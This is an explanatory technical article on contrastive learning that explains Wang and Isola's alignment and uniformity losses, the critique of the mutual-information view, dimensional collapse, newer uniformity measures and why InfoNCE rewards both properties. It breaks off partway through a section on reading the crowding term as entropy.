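# Alignment and uniformity in contrastive learning: what they explain about learned representations

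## How contrastive learning works and how its features are judged

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, or encoder, turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a feature vector, representation or embedding. Training pulls together the feature vectors of two randomly altered copies of each item and pushes apart the vectors of different items. Engineers can then reuse the vectors for downstream tasks such as classification. Wang and Isola (2020) proposed in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that two properties, alignment and uniformity, explain why these features are useful. Alignment means that copies of one item land close together, and uniformity means that the features as a whole spread evenly over a sphere.

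The method remains in wide use. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, call it a cornerstone of unsupervised representation learning, with applications in vision and language. *MInCo* (2025) applies the same loss to reinforcement learning from images that contain distractions, and *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) uses it to make an image generator's pictures more varied.

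### One image through training

Most image systems follow the recipe of SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Given a photograph of a dog, the program cuts out a random region, resizes it, sometimes flips it, distorts its colours and blurs it. It then repeats the process on the original photograph with new random choices. Each alteration is called an augmentation, and each altered copy is called a view. One view might show the dog's head with a green tint, and the other its hind legs and some blurred grass. The two views form a positive pair.

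Both views pass through the same encoder. In SimCLR this is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, which outputs 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, reduces these to 128. SimCLR then divides this vector by its length, so every vector has length one. Vectors of length one in m dimensions form a hypersphere. The dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

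After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the 2,048 numbers. Chen and colleagues found that classification results were more than 10% better with this earlier layer than with the layer after the head. So the features people use are not quite the ones the loss acts on. Theorists mostly ignore the difference and write f for the whole chain from the input to the hypersphere, as in the formula below.

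SimCLR contrasts the dog's two views with negative samples, which are views of the other images in the same batch. A batch of 8,192 images yields 16,384 views, so the view being compared, called the anchor, has 16,382 negatives after excluding itself and its partner. An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018), instead used a memory bank that stored a feature vector for every training image.

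The loss sets a multiple-choice question: which of all these candidates is the anchor's partner? Its usual name is InfoNCE, and in the notation of Wang and Isola it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(f;\tau,M)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here x is the anchor, y is its partner, and the x's with a minus sign are the M negatives, drawn independently from the data. The product f(x)ᵀf(y) is the similarity of two feature vectors. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity; a small value makes the loss concentrate on the negatives most similar to the anchor. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one. Its value is the probability given to the true partner. E is the average over random draws of pairs and negatives. Some versions of the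 loss differ slightly. For instance, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, leave the positive pair out of the denominator and cite evidence that this improves results.

A numerical example shows both forces. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are 16,382 negatives, all at right angles to the anchor. If the partner's similarity to the anchor is 0.5, its probability is about 0.9% and the loss is 4.7. If the similarity rises to 0.9, the probability rises to 33% and the loss falls to 1.1. If ten of the negatives then move to a similarity of 0.9 as well, the partner's probability falls back to about 8%. The network can therefore lower its loss by moving the partner closer to the anchor or by moving nearby negatives away, and gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps, does both.

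### Why the features have length one

Dividing each vector by its length prevents the network from lowering the loss just by making its vectors longer. Suppose the anchor's dot product is 0.6 with its partner and 0.5 with a single negative, and τ is 1. The softmax then gives the partner a probability of 52%. Multiplying every feature vector by ten raises the dot products to 60 and 50, and the partner's probability to more than 99.99%. The loss falls almost to zero, although no vector has changed direction and the items are no easier to tell apart.

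Chen and colleagues measured the effect of normalising features on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With normalised features and a temperature of 0.1, the network picked out the right partner among 4,096 examples 87.8% of the time, and a classifier built on its features reached 64.4% accuracy. Without normalisation, the network did better at the training task, at 91.7% to 92.1%, but the classifier reached only 57.0% to 57.2%. A theory of contrastive learning therefore can't assume that a network that gets better at matching pairs is learning better features. The size of normalisation's advantage also depends on the temperature, since normalised features with τ equal to 1 reached just 58.0%.

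The hypersphere also has a geometric advantage. Wang and Isola point out that a tight cluster on a sphere forms a cap, which a single hyperplane can separate from everything else. In ordinary space, a single hyperplane may not be enough, because a cluster can sit in the middle of the others.

### Two tests of quality

Researchers most often test features by looking for that flat cut. In a linear probe, they freeze the encoder, compute features for a labelled dataset, and train a linear classifier on them. The classifier computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. Its accuracy on new items measures the quality of the features. The classifier is deliberately weak because a powerful one could compensate for badly arranged features, and its accuracy would then be a poor measure of the encoder. In 2020, SimCLR's standard network scored 69.3%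 on ImageNet in this test, and a version four times as wide scored 76.5%, which matched a standard ResNet-50 trained on the labels.

The nearest-neighbour test needs no trained classifier. It gives a new image the most common label among the k labelled images whose features are most similar to its own. This is stricter than a linear probe in one way, because a probe can learn to ignore directions in feature space that are unrelated to the classes, while the nearest-neighbour test uses the encoder's distances unchanged.

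Both tests judge features against one particular set of labels. Features that separate dogs from cars may be poor for locating the dog in the picture, and neither test would measure this if its labels were only object categories.

### The puzzle

The training procedure distinguishes individual images and does not use class labels. Photographs of two different dogs count as negatives for each other, so the loss pushes them apart just as it pushes a dog away from a car. With 1,000 equally common classes, about 16 of SimCLR's 16,382 negatives belong to the anchor's own class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one negative in ten does. When Zhang and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 features before and after SimCLR training, they still found that images of the same class had gathered into groups.

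Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, argue that learning to ignore crops and colour changes does not by itself explain why a network's features are useful for recognising objects. Cropping, colour jitter and blur are low-level operations that seem to have nothing to do with object recognition. Hand-built features can also ignore some of them, for example by converting every picture to grey and evening out its local contrast, but such features are not particularly useful for recognition. Contrastive training with the same augmentations nonetheless yields features whose nearest-neighbour accuracy approaches that of supervised learning.

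Success at the training task does not explain the result either. When Chen and colleagues applied only one kind of augmentation, the network could identify positive pairs almost perfectly, but its features were poor.

### The explanation from mutual information

Before 2020 the usual explanation came from information theory. The mutual information of two variables measures how much one of them reveals about the other:

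$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two are independent. The link to contrastive learning is an inequality. If N is the number of candidates in the multiple-choice question (the partner plus the negatives), then

$$I(f(x);f(y))\;\ge\;\log N-\mathcal{L}$$

A network that guesses at random has a loss of log N, and the inequality then guarantees no shared information. As the loss falls, the guaranteed amount rises, up to a ceiling of log N. So training seemed to maximise the information that the features of two views share. This explanation was appealing because two views of the dog have the dog in common but not the tint or the position of the crop, so features that keep only what is common should keep the dog. It also had a precedent in Ralph Linsker's 1988 InfoMax principle, that representations should preserve as much information about the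 input as possible.

Mutual information does not measure how features are arranged, because any reversible transformation of the features leaves it unchanged. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a PNG file, which holds exactly the same information as the original image. A linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels.

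They also tested the explanation directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used the top and bottom halves of each digit as the two views, then classified the digit from the features of the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half scored about 85%, and networks trained with labels scored about 94%.

One experiment used encoders that are reversible by construction, so the mutual information between the halves is at its maximum throughout training. Classification accuracy still rose during training, along with the estimated bound, so something other than mutual information must have improved. A reversible encoder of the same design could also be trained to make the digits hard to classify. Its accuracy fell below that of raw pixels, even though its mutual information was still maximal.

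Another experiment varied the critic, the function that scores how well two feature vectors fit together. In the InfoNCE formula above, the critic is the dot product divided by τ. A more flexible critic can bring the bound closer to the true mutual information, so on the information view it should give better features. Tschannen and colleagues compared a bilinear critic (a dot product with a learned matrix in between), a separable critic that first passes each vector through its own small network, and a flexible network that takes both vectors at once. Averaged over 20 runs, features from the flexible critic barely beat the 85% of raw pixels, while features from both simpler critics did clearly better. The order was the same on CIFAR-10.

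People often summarise this as "tighter bounds give worse features", but that describes only the results with a different estimator, NWJ (named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), under which the flexible critic achieved a tighter bound. Under InfoNCE, all the critics came close to the ceiling, which is log 128, or about 4.85, for a batch of 128, yet their features differed in quality. This seems just as damaging to the idea that the bound explains feature quality, because something else must account for the difference between encoders with nearly equal bounds.

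Estimating mutual information more accurately did not improve the learned features in a 2025 study by Ryu and colleagues. Poor estimates might have hidden a link between mutual information and feature quality, because *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) had shown that such lower bounds become badly biased or very noisy when the true value is large. Ryu and colleagues first proved that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information for any finite number of candidates. When the true value is 2 bits, its estimate is at most about 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. They then added another answer to the multiple-choice question, "none of these is the partner", which removes an ambiguity of scale in what the network learns. The corrected method tracked the true mutual information more closely than its rivals on standard benchmarks. But with a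 small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the linear probe reached 65.74% with the correction and 65.98% without it.

The older reading persists despite these results. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) states as a lemma that minimising InfoNCE is equivalent to maximising mutual information, and derives this from the inequality above. But the inequality guarantees only that mutual information is high when the loss is low, not that it rises as the loss falls. With the reversible encoders, the bound rose while the true mutual information stayed the same.

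Because of this failure, Wang and Isola asked which arrangement of points on the hypersphere makes the loss small, instead of treating the loss as an estimate of some other quantity.

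## What alignment and uniformity mean and how they are measured

Wang and Isola defined two losses to describe how features are arranged. The alignment loss compares the features of positive pairs, and the uniformity loss compares the features of items drawn independently. Neither uses class labels. Lower is better for both, and they can be used directly to train a network.

### Alignment

The alignment loss is the average distance between the features of a positive pair, raised to a power α:

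$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f;\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha}$$

Here x and y form a positive pair, and α is a positive number, usually 2. When α is 2, each pair contributes its squared distance, which equals 2 − 2f(x)ᵀf(y) because all features have length one. A pair mapped to the same point contributes 0, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.2, and a pair at right angles contributes 2.

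The power α matters when some pairs are much further apart than others. Suppose one encoder puts half its pairs 0.2 apart and the other half 1.0 apart, while another puts every pair 0.6 apart. With α = 1, both score 0.6. With α = 2, the uneven encoder scores 0.52 and the even one 0.36.

An encoder has perfect alignment if f(x) = f(y) with probability one over positive pairs. An encoder can easily achieve this by giving every image the same vector, but it is then useless. This failure is called collapse, and it is the reason for also measuring uniformity.

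### Uniformity

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(f;t)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^2}\right],\qquad t>0$$

Here x and y are independent draws from the data, so they are usually different items. The exponential is the Gaussian potential of the two points, which is 1 when they coincide and falls as they separate. With t = 2, the default in the published code, it is about 0.59 for points 30 degrees apart, 0.018 for points at right angles and 0.0003 for opposite points. Close pairs therefore dominate the average, and the loss is high when many features are close together. With a larger t, two points must be closer to contribute as much to the average.

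An encoder has perfect uniformity if its features follow the uniform distribution on the hypersphere, in which any two patches of equal area are equally likely to contain a feature. The loss then takes its lowest possible value, which in m dimensions is

$$-2t+\log\left(1+\frac{2t^2}{m}+\dots\right)$$

The dots stand for further positive terms, which shrink quickly when m is large. The highest possible value is 0, which occurs only with complete collapse. With t = 2, the minimum is −1.58 on a circle, −2.08 on an ordinary sphere and −3.94 in 128 dimensions. As m grows, the minimum approaches −2t, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles and so have a squared distance of about 2.

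An encoder can't always achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity. If the data consist of augmented copies of 50,000 photographs, a perfectly aligned encoder produces at most 50,000 distinct points, and a finite set of points is not a uniform distribution. Perfect uniformity may also be impossible by itself. Wang and Isola give the example of data that vary in fewer dimensions than the hypersphere has.

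### Why a Gaussian potential

A simpler measure of spread would be the average dot product between independent features. But this average equals the squared length of the mean feature vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[u^\top v]=\|\mathbb{E}[u]\|^2$$

Any feature distribution with zero mean minimises the average dot product between features, even one that puts half the features at a single point and the other half at the opposite point. The average squared distance has the same defect, because it equals 2 minus twice the average dot product.

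Wang and Isola show that the Gaussian potential does not have this defect: the uniform distribution is its only minimiser. Write I(μ) for the average potential between two independent draws from a distribution μ, and σ for the uniform distribution. By symmetry, the average potential between a fixed point and a uniform draw is the same wherever the fixed point sits. When one writes μ as σ plus a difference and expands, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

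$$I(\mu)=I(\sigma)+I(\mu-\sigma)$$

The Gaussian potential is strictly positive definite, so the last term is positive unless μ and σ are the same. For the dot product, the corresponding term is the squared length of the mean, which is zero for many distributions besides the uniform one.

Real computations use finite batches, so Wang and Isola also state a result for finite sets. As N grows, the sets of N points with the lowest total potential converge to the uniform distribution, in the sense that the average of any continuous function over the points approaches its average over the whole hypersphere.

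A power series shows what the Gaussian potential adds to the dot product. With s = uᵀv and t = 2,

$$e^{-2\|u-v\|^2}=e^{-4}\left(1+4s+8s^2+\dots\right)$$

The average of s depends only on the mean of the features. The average of s² depends on their variances and correlations, and the averages of higher powers depend on finer structure such as clumps.

Other potentials, including some from the physics of repelling charges, also have the uniform distribution as their only minimiser. Wang and Isola chose the Gaussian potential because it is related to known results on optimal point sets and closely resembles the part of the contrastive loss that involves negatives.

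### An example on the circle

The table compares five arrangements in two dimensions, with t = 2. In the last column, each position holds exactly one point.

| Arrangement | Average dot product | Uniformity loss, counting self-pairs | Uniformity loss, leaving out self-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite points | 0 | −0.69 | −8.00 |
| Four evenly spaced points | 0 | −1.35 | −4.40 |
| Eight evenly spaced points | 0 | −1.57 | −2.36 |
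| Full uniform distribution | 0 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| All features at one point | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the two opposite points, half of all independently drawn pairs contain the same point twice and have a potential of 1, while the other half contain opposite points and have a potential of e⁻⁸. The average potential is just over one half, and its logarithm, the loss, is −0.69. With four points, a quarter of pairs coincide, half are at right angles and a quarter are opposite, so the average is 0.259 and the loss is −1.35. The average dot product is 0 for both sets of points and for the full uniform distribution, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

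Eight points come within 0.002 of the minimum, so with t = 2 the measure is too coarse to distinguish eight tight clusters from a continuous ring. A larger t would distinguish them.

The last column matters because Wang and Isola's published code compares each vector in a batch only with the others. For very small sets this reverses the order: two opposite points score −8, far below the supposed minimum, and adding more evenly spaced points makes the score worse. The two versions are related by

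$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{without}}=\log\frac{B\,e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{with}}}-1}{B-1}$$

where B is the batch size. With 1,000 features in four clusters on the circle, the difference is only about 0.003. It is larger in high dimensions, where the average potential is itself small. For 768 features in 128 dimensions, a score of −3.94 without self-pairs becomes −3.87 with them. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the batch size and the treatment of self-pairs match.

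### How uniformity differs from similar properties

A zero mean does not imply uniformity, as the circle example shows, and neither does equal variance in every direction. *Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in d dimensions. The features lie on the coordinate axes at distance √d from the origin, with the same number on each positive and negative half-axis. Their mean is zero and their covariance matrix is the identity, so the variance is one in every direction. After normalisation, however, they occupy only 2d points on the hypersphere. In two dimensions this is the four-point arrangement from the table.

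Entropy is related to uniformity because the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution on the hypersphere, but the two can differ for other distributions. Differential entropy, the version used for continuous variables, is minus infinity for any finite set of points, so it doesn't distinguish two clusters from four, whereas the uniformity loss does. Wang and Isola connect the loss to entropy by replacing each point with a small, smooth probability density and estimating the entropy of the resulting distribution.

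They also describe uniform features as preserving as much information about the data as possible, but features can preserve this information without being uniform. An encoder could send 1,000 images to 1,000 distinct points inside one tiny patch. Each feature would still identify its image exactly, but the uniformity loss would be close to 0, its worst value. Uniformity measures how far apart the points are, which matters if a simple classifier or a nearest-neighbour search has to use them.

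Uniformity does not measure whether classes form groups. The uniformity loss is the same whether ten classes occupy ten separate arcs of a circle or the same points carry randomly shuffled labels. Very tight class clusters raise the loss. When Wang and Isola trained encoders with two-dimensional outputs on CIFAR-10, contrastive training without labels spread the features more evenly than supervised training did.

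### Dimensional collapse

A network can avoid complete collapse and still leave much of the hypersphere unused. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional outputs. The singular values of this matrix measure how much the features vary along each of 128 perpendicular directions. Some had dropped to zero, so the features occupied only some of the available dimensions, which is called dimensional collapse. This was surprising in contrastive learning because one would expect the repulsion between negatives to push features into every dimension.

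Jing and colleagues found two causes by analysing simplified linear networks. In a network with one weight matrix W, training changes the weights according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

where t here is training time. The matrix Σ̂₀ describes how much different items vary, and Σ̂₁ describes how much two views of one item vary, both with weights that come from the softmax. If the augmentations cause more variation in some direction than the data do, X has a negative eigenvalue there. With X held fixed, the weights in that direction shrink exponentially towards zero. Strong colour changes, for example, could make such a network drop colour altogether.

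The other cause operates even with weak augmentations, but only in networks with more than one layer. In a two-layer linear network, the matching singular values σ₁ and σ₂ of the weight matrices grow according to

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,(v^\top X v)$$

where v is the corresponding input direction, and σ₂ follows the same rule with the roles exchanged. Directions that start small therefore grow slowly and stay far behind the others. These derivations are for linear networks, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully explain what happens with a nonlinear projection head.

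Where the collapse occurs also matters, because a collapsed output does not show that the features people use have collapsed. Jing and colleagues found that the 2,048 numbers engineers keep after training collapsed when they trained the model without a projection head, but that adding the head prevented this. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 66.5% with the standard two-layer head and 51.5% without one.

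### The objection to the uniformity loss

The main objection to the uniformity loss is that it barely changes under dimensional collapse. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, drew vectors from an isotropic Gaussian, normalised them and set a growing share of their coordinates to zero. The loss stayed almost constant even with 80% of the coordinates at zero.

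The power series above explains this. If the features spread evenly over k dimensions, the average of s is zero and the average of s² is 1/k, so the average potential is roughly e⁻⁴(1 + 8/k). When k is large, changing it has little effect on the score. Features that fill all 256 dimensions score −3.97, and features that fill only 51 of them score −3.84. Losing four fifths of the dimensions therefore changes the score by only 0.13, on a scale that runs from 0 to about −4.

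Fang and colleagues set out four properties that a measure of uniformity should have:

- Changing the order of the items leaves it unchanged.
- Duplicating the whole dataset leaves it unchanged.
- Writing every feature vector twice, end to end, makes the score worse, because the extra coordinates are redundant.
- Appending zeros to every feature vector makes the score worse, because the extra dimensions are empty.

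Fang and colleagues prove that the 2020 measure has only the property about order. It fails on duplicated data only because it leaves out self-pairs; if they were included, duplication would not change the result. The failures on repeated coordinates and appended zeros are more serious, because they occur whether or not self-pairs are included. Appending zeros does not change the distance between any two points, so a measure built only from distances does not change either. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly around a circle. Adding a third coordinate of zero turns the points into a ring on an otherwise empty sphere, but the loss stays at −1.58.

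Comparing each score with the minimum for its dimension would do little to defend the 2020 measure in practice, because the minimums for 128 and 256 dimensions differ by only 0.03. The comparison would make a larger difference for the ring, whose score is 0.50 above the sphere's minimum of −2.08.

### A measure based on the covariance

Fang and colleagues proposed a replacement that uses the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. In high dimensions, the uniform distribution on the hypersphere is close to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/m in each direction. They treat the features as Gaussian too, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, for which the distance has an exact formula:

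$$\mathcal{W}_2=\sqrt{\|\mu\|_2^2+1+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)-\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\right)}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For features of length one, ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ) always equals 1, so the formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{W}_2=\sqrt{2-\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\right)}$$

The remaining trace is the sum of the features' standard deviations along the principal directions, which is largest when they are all equal. The measure, which has all four properties, is 0 in that case and 1.41 under complete collapse. If the features spread evenly over a fraction r of the dimensions, it is √(2 − 2√r), so losing 80% of the dimensions raises it from 0 to 1.05.

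They then added this measure to the training losses of existing methods and trained ResNet-18 models for 500 epochs. The results below are for CIFAR-100. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that stores negatives in a queue, BYOL trains without negatives, and Barlow Twins penalises correlations between coordinates.

| Training loss | Linear-probe accuracy | Wasserstein measure | Uniformity loss | Alignment loss |
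|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 60.27% | 1.07 | −3.60 | 0.46 |
| MoCo v2 + uniformity loss | 61.21% | 0.98 | −3.81 | 0.52 |
| MoCo v2 + Wasserstein | 63.68% | 0.28 | −3.86 | 0.66 |
| BYOL | 63.66% | 1.20 | −2.87 | 0.33 |
| BYOL + uniformity loss | 62.68% | 1.08 | −3.70 | 0.51 |
| BYOL + Wasserstein | 65.16% | 0.36 | −3.91 | 0.69 |
| Barlow Twins | 68.19% | 0.23 | −3.91 | 0.75 |
| Barlow Twins + Wasserstein | 68.47% | 0.19 | −3.91 | 0.79 |

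For MoCo v2, the drop from 1.07 to 0.28 is the same as if the features had gone from being spread evenly over 18% of the dimensions to 92%. The singular values also show that the Wasserstein term removed collapsed dimensions from both MoCo v2 and BYOL, while the uniformity loss did not.

Alignment got worse as uniformity improved. The average cosine between two views of an image fell from 0.77 to 0.67 in MoCo v2, and from 0.84 to 0.66 in BYOL. Accuracy still rose, so in these cases the extra spread more than made up for the lost closeness. The gain was only 0.28 percentage points for Barlow Twins, whose features were already well spread, and 0.05 for Zero-CL, which also removes correlations. Differences that small could easily be noise. The BYOL comparison with the uniformity loss may also be unfair, because Fang and colleagues list that run without the extra predictor network BYOL normally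 uses.

The uniformity loss reacts weakly to collapse, but it can still be used to compare encoders. It ranks the eight unmodified methods that Fang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 in the same order as the newer measure, except for the position of BYOL. Most of its values, however, fall in a narrow range near −4.

The Wasserstein measure also has a weakness, because it depends only on the mean and covariance. Zhao and colleagues' points on the axes, once normalised, get a perfect score of 0. So do the four evenly spaced points on the circle, although their uniformity loss is well above the minimum. The uniformity loss separates such cases less clearly in high dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the points on the axes score −3.81, against a minimum of −3.94. Fang and colleagues say that their four properties may not fully characterise a good measure.

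### Measures from 2025 and 2026

*T-REGS* (Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points in a batch. Training maximises the length of this tree while keeping the features close to length one, which pushes apart the two points joined by each line. If the batch has at most one more point than there are dimensions, the tree is longest when all points are equally far apart. For very large samples, the uniform distribution gives the longest tree.

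Tree length is sensitive to clumping as well as to collapse. If 1,000 points sit in four tight, evenly spaced clusters on a unit circle, only three lines in the tree are long, and the total length is about 4.2. Spacing the same points evenly gives about 6.3. When Mordacq and colleagues set coordinates to zero in 10,000 vectors of 1,024 dimensions, their measure changed much as the Wasserstein measure did. They also object that the Wasserstein formula requires matrix square roots, which can be numerically unstable.

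The effect on accuracy was similar too. On CIFAR-100, adding the tree term to BYOL raised accuracy from 63.7% to 65.7%, compared with 65.2% for the Wasserstein term. With Barlow Twins, both terms gave 68.5%. On ImageNet, the tree term added 0.7 points to BYOL and 0.1 to Barlow Twins. A better measure of spread seems to help mainly when the original method leaves much of the space unused.

Another approach uses formal statistical tests of uniformity. *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) turns three such tests into training losses and argues that the choice between them affects the learned features. Some tests favour local clusters, which suit object classification, while others favour points that all repel one another, which suit continuous textures. The uniform distribution is ideal under every test, but the tests penalise departures from it differently, and a trained network always departs from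 it somewhat.

Zhao and colleagues prove that how tightly the Gaussian potential controls the contrastive loss depends on t, and that the strongest form of their guarantee requires t ≥ 1/(2τ), where τ is the temperature. The usual t = 2 satisfies this only for temperatures of at least 0.25, and SimCLR's temperature of 0.1 would need t ≥ 5. No measure based only on means and covariances gives such a guarantee.

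The statistical theory of uniformity testing in high dimensions is still developing. *Exact detection threshold of the packing test* (2026) calls the subject "comparatively underexplored", and *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (2025) cites deep learning as one motivation for new tests.

Researchers still use the 2020 formula. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), a study of embedding spaces, includes it alongside IsoScore, which is computed from the variances along the principal directions. Using both makes sense because the variances reveal dimensional collapse, and the 2020 formula's Gaussian potential can reveal clumps that leave the variances equal.

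## Why the contrastive loss rewards both properties

Although the contrastive loss does not explicitly measure how evenly the features spread, Wang and Isola proved (Theorem 1) that it approaches a sum of two terms as the number of negatives M grows without limit. Perfect alignment minimises one term, and perfect uniformity minimises the other if any encoder can achieve it.

### Splitting the loss

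The loss is minus the logarithm of a fraction, and the logarithm of a fraction is a difference of two logarithms. The numerator is a single exponential, so its logarithm is just the partner's similarity divided by τ. This gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{f(x)^\top f(y)}{\tau}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}\right)\right]$$

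The left average falls when partners move closer together, and the right average falls when negatives move away from the anchor. The partner's similarity also appears in the right average, so the split is not yet complete.

### Letting the number of negatives grow

The loss itself has no finite limit. A network that guesses at random has a loss of log(M + 1), which keeps growing with M. Wang and Isola therefore subtract log M, which amounts to dividing everything inside the right-hand logarithm by M:

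$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(\frac{1}{M}e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}\right)\right]$$

The partner's contribution now vanishes as M grows, because its exponential can never exceed e^(1/τ). The rest is an average over M independent draws, which approaches its expected value by the law of large numbers. All similarities lie between −1 and 1, so everything stays bounded, and this allows one to take the limit inside the outer average. The result is

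$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\left(\mathcal{L}-\log M\right)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\right]\right]$$

We can call the left part the alignment term and the right part the crowding term, since the right part's inner average is large when many other features lie close to f(x).

Wang and Isola also show that the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks at least as fast as M^(−1/2), so four times as many negatives halve the guaranteed error. The constants in this bound grow exponentially as the temperature τ falls. One part of the bound, e^(2/τ)/M, is about 30,000 for τ = 0.1 and SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, which makes the bound useless there. The actual gap is much smaller but not negligible, as the table shows for perfectly aligned and uniform features in 128 dimensions.

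| Temperature | M = 256 | M = 16,382 | M = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| τ = 0.1 | 4.08 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the partner's own exponential. At τ = 0.1 this term is about 22,000, the same as the total from 22,000 negatives at right angles to the anchor. With 16,382 negatives, the softmax gives the partner a probability of about 48%. The pull towards the partner is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is about half as strong as in the limit. Theorem 1 therefore describes training well at τ = 0.5 but only roughly at τ = 0.1.

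### What minimises each term

For features of length one, the alignment term is a rescaled version of the alignment loss with α = 2:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right]=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}-2}{2\tau}$$

The alignment term is smallest exactly when the two embeddings in a positive pair coincide with probability one. An encoder that maps every input to the same point also achieves this minimum, so the term that penalizes embeddings for being close together has to rule out this collapse.

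The crowding term is the average of log C(u) over features u, where C(u) is the average of e^(uᵀv/τ) over features v and measures the crowding at u. The uniform distribution minimises the logarithm of the average crowding, because that equals the uniformity loss with t = 1/(2τ), plus a constant. But the average of the logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average and is often smaller, so some uneven distribution might make the crowding term smaller than the uniform one does.

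Wang and Isola rule this out in three steps. They first show that some distribution μ attains the minimum. They then move a little probability towards a region T. At a minimum this cannot change the term to first order, which gives

$$1=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{C_T(u)}{C(u)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\log C(u)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\log C(u)\right]$$

where C_T is the crowding caused by the features in T alone, and the subscript on each average shows where u comes from. If T shrinks to the most crowded places, where C is close to its maximum C*, the first average on the right is at least 1 in the limit. The average of log C over all features must then be at least log C*. No feature has a crowding above C*, so they must all have exactly that value.

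When crowding is the same for every feature, the average of its logarithm equals the logarithm of its average, so the minimiser must also have the lowest uniformity loss among these evenly crowded distributions. The uniform distribution is one of them, by symmetry, and it has the lowest uniformity loss of any distribution.

### Where the logarithm sits

The crowding term and the uniformity loss have the same minimiser but differ elsewhere. The table compares three positions of the logarithm for features on a circle, with τ = 0.5.

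| Features | Outside both averages (uniformity loss plus 2) | Between the averages (crowding term) | Inside both averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at one point, half at the opposite point | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Three quarters at one point, one quarter at the opposite point | 1.54 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

Moving the logarithm all the way inside cancels the exponential and leaves the average dot product, which is the same for two opposite points as for an even ring. The other two positions give different values only when some features are more crowded than others. In the uneven example, the crowding is 5.58 at the large cluster and 1.95 at the small one. The contrastive loss weights every anchor equally, while the uniformity loss weights each feature in proportion to its crowding, so a feature in the large cluster counts 2.9 times as much as one in the small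 cluster.

The standard uniformity loss understates how strongly InfoNCE penalises dimensional collapse at low temperatures. That loss uses t = 2, whereas InfoNCE's crowding term corresponds to t = 5 at τ = 0.1. If features that filled 256 dimensions evenly come to fill only 51, the uniformity loss rises by 0.13 and the crowding term by 0.77.

### Reading the crowding term as entropy

For a dataset of N items with features u₁ to u_N, the crowding term is the average of log C over those features:

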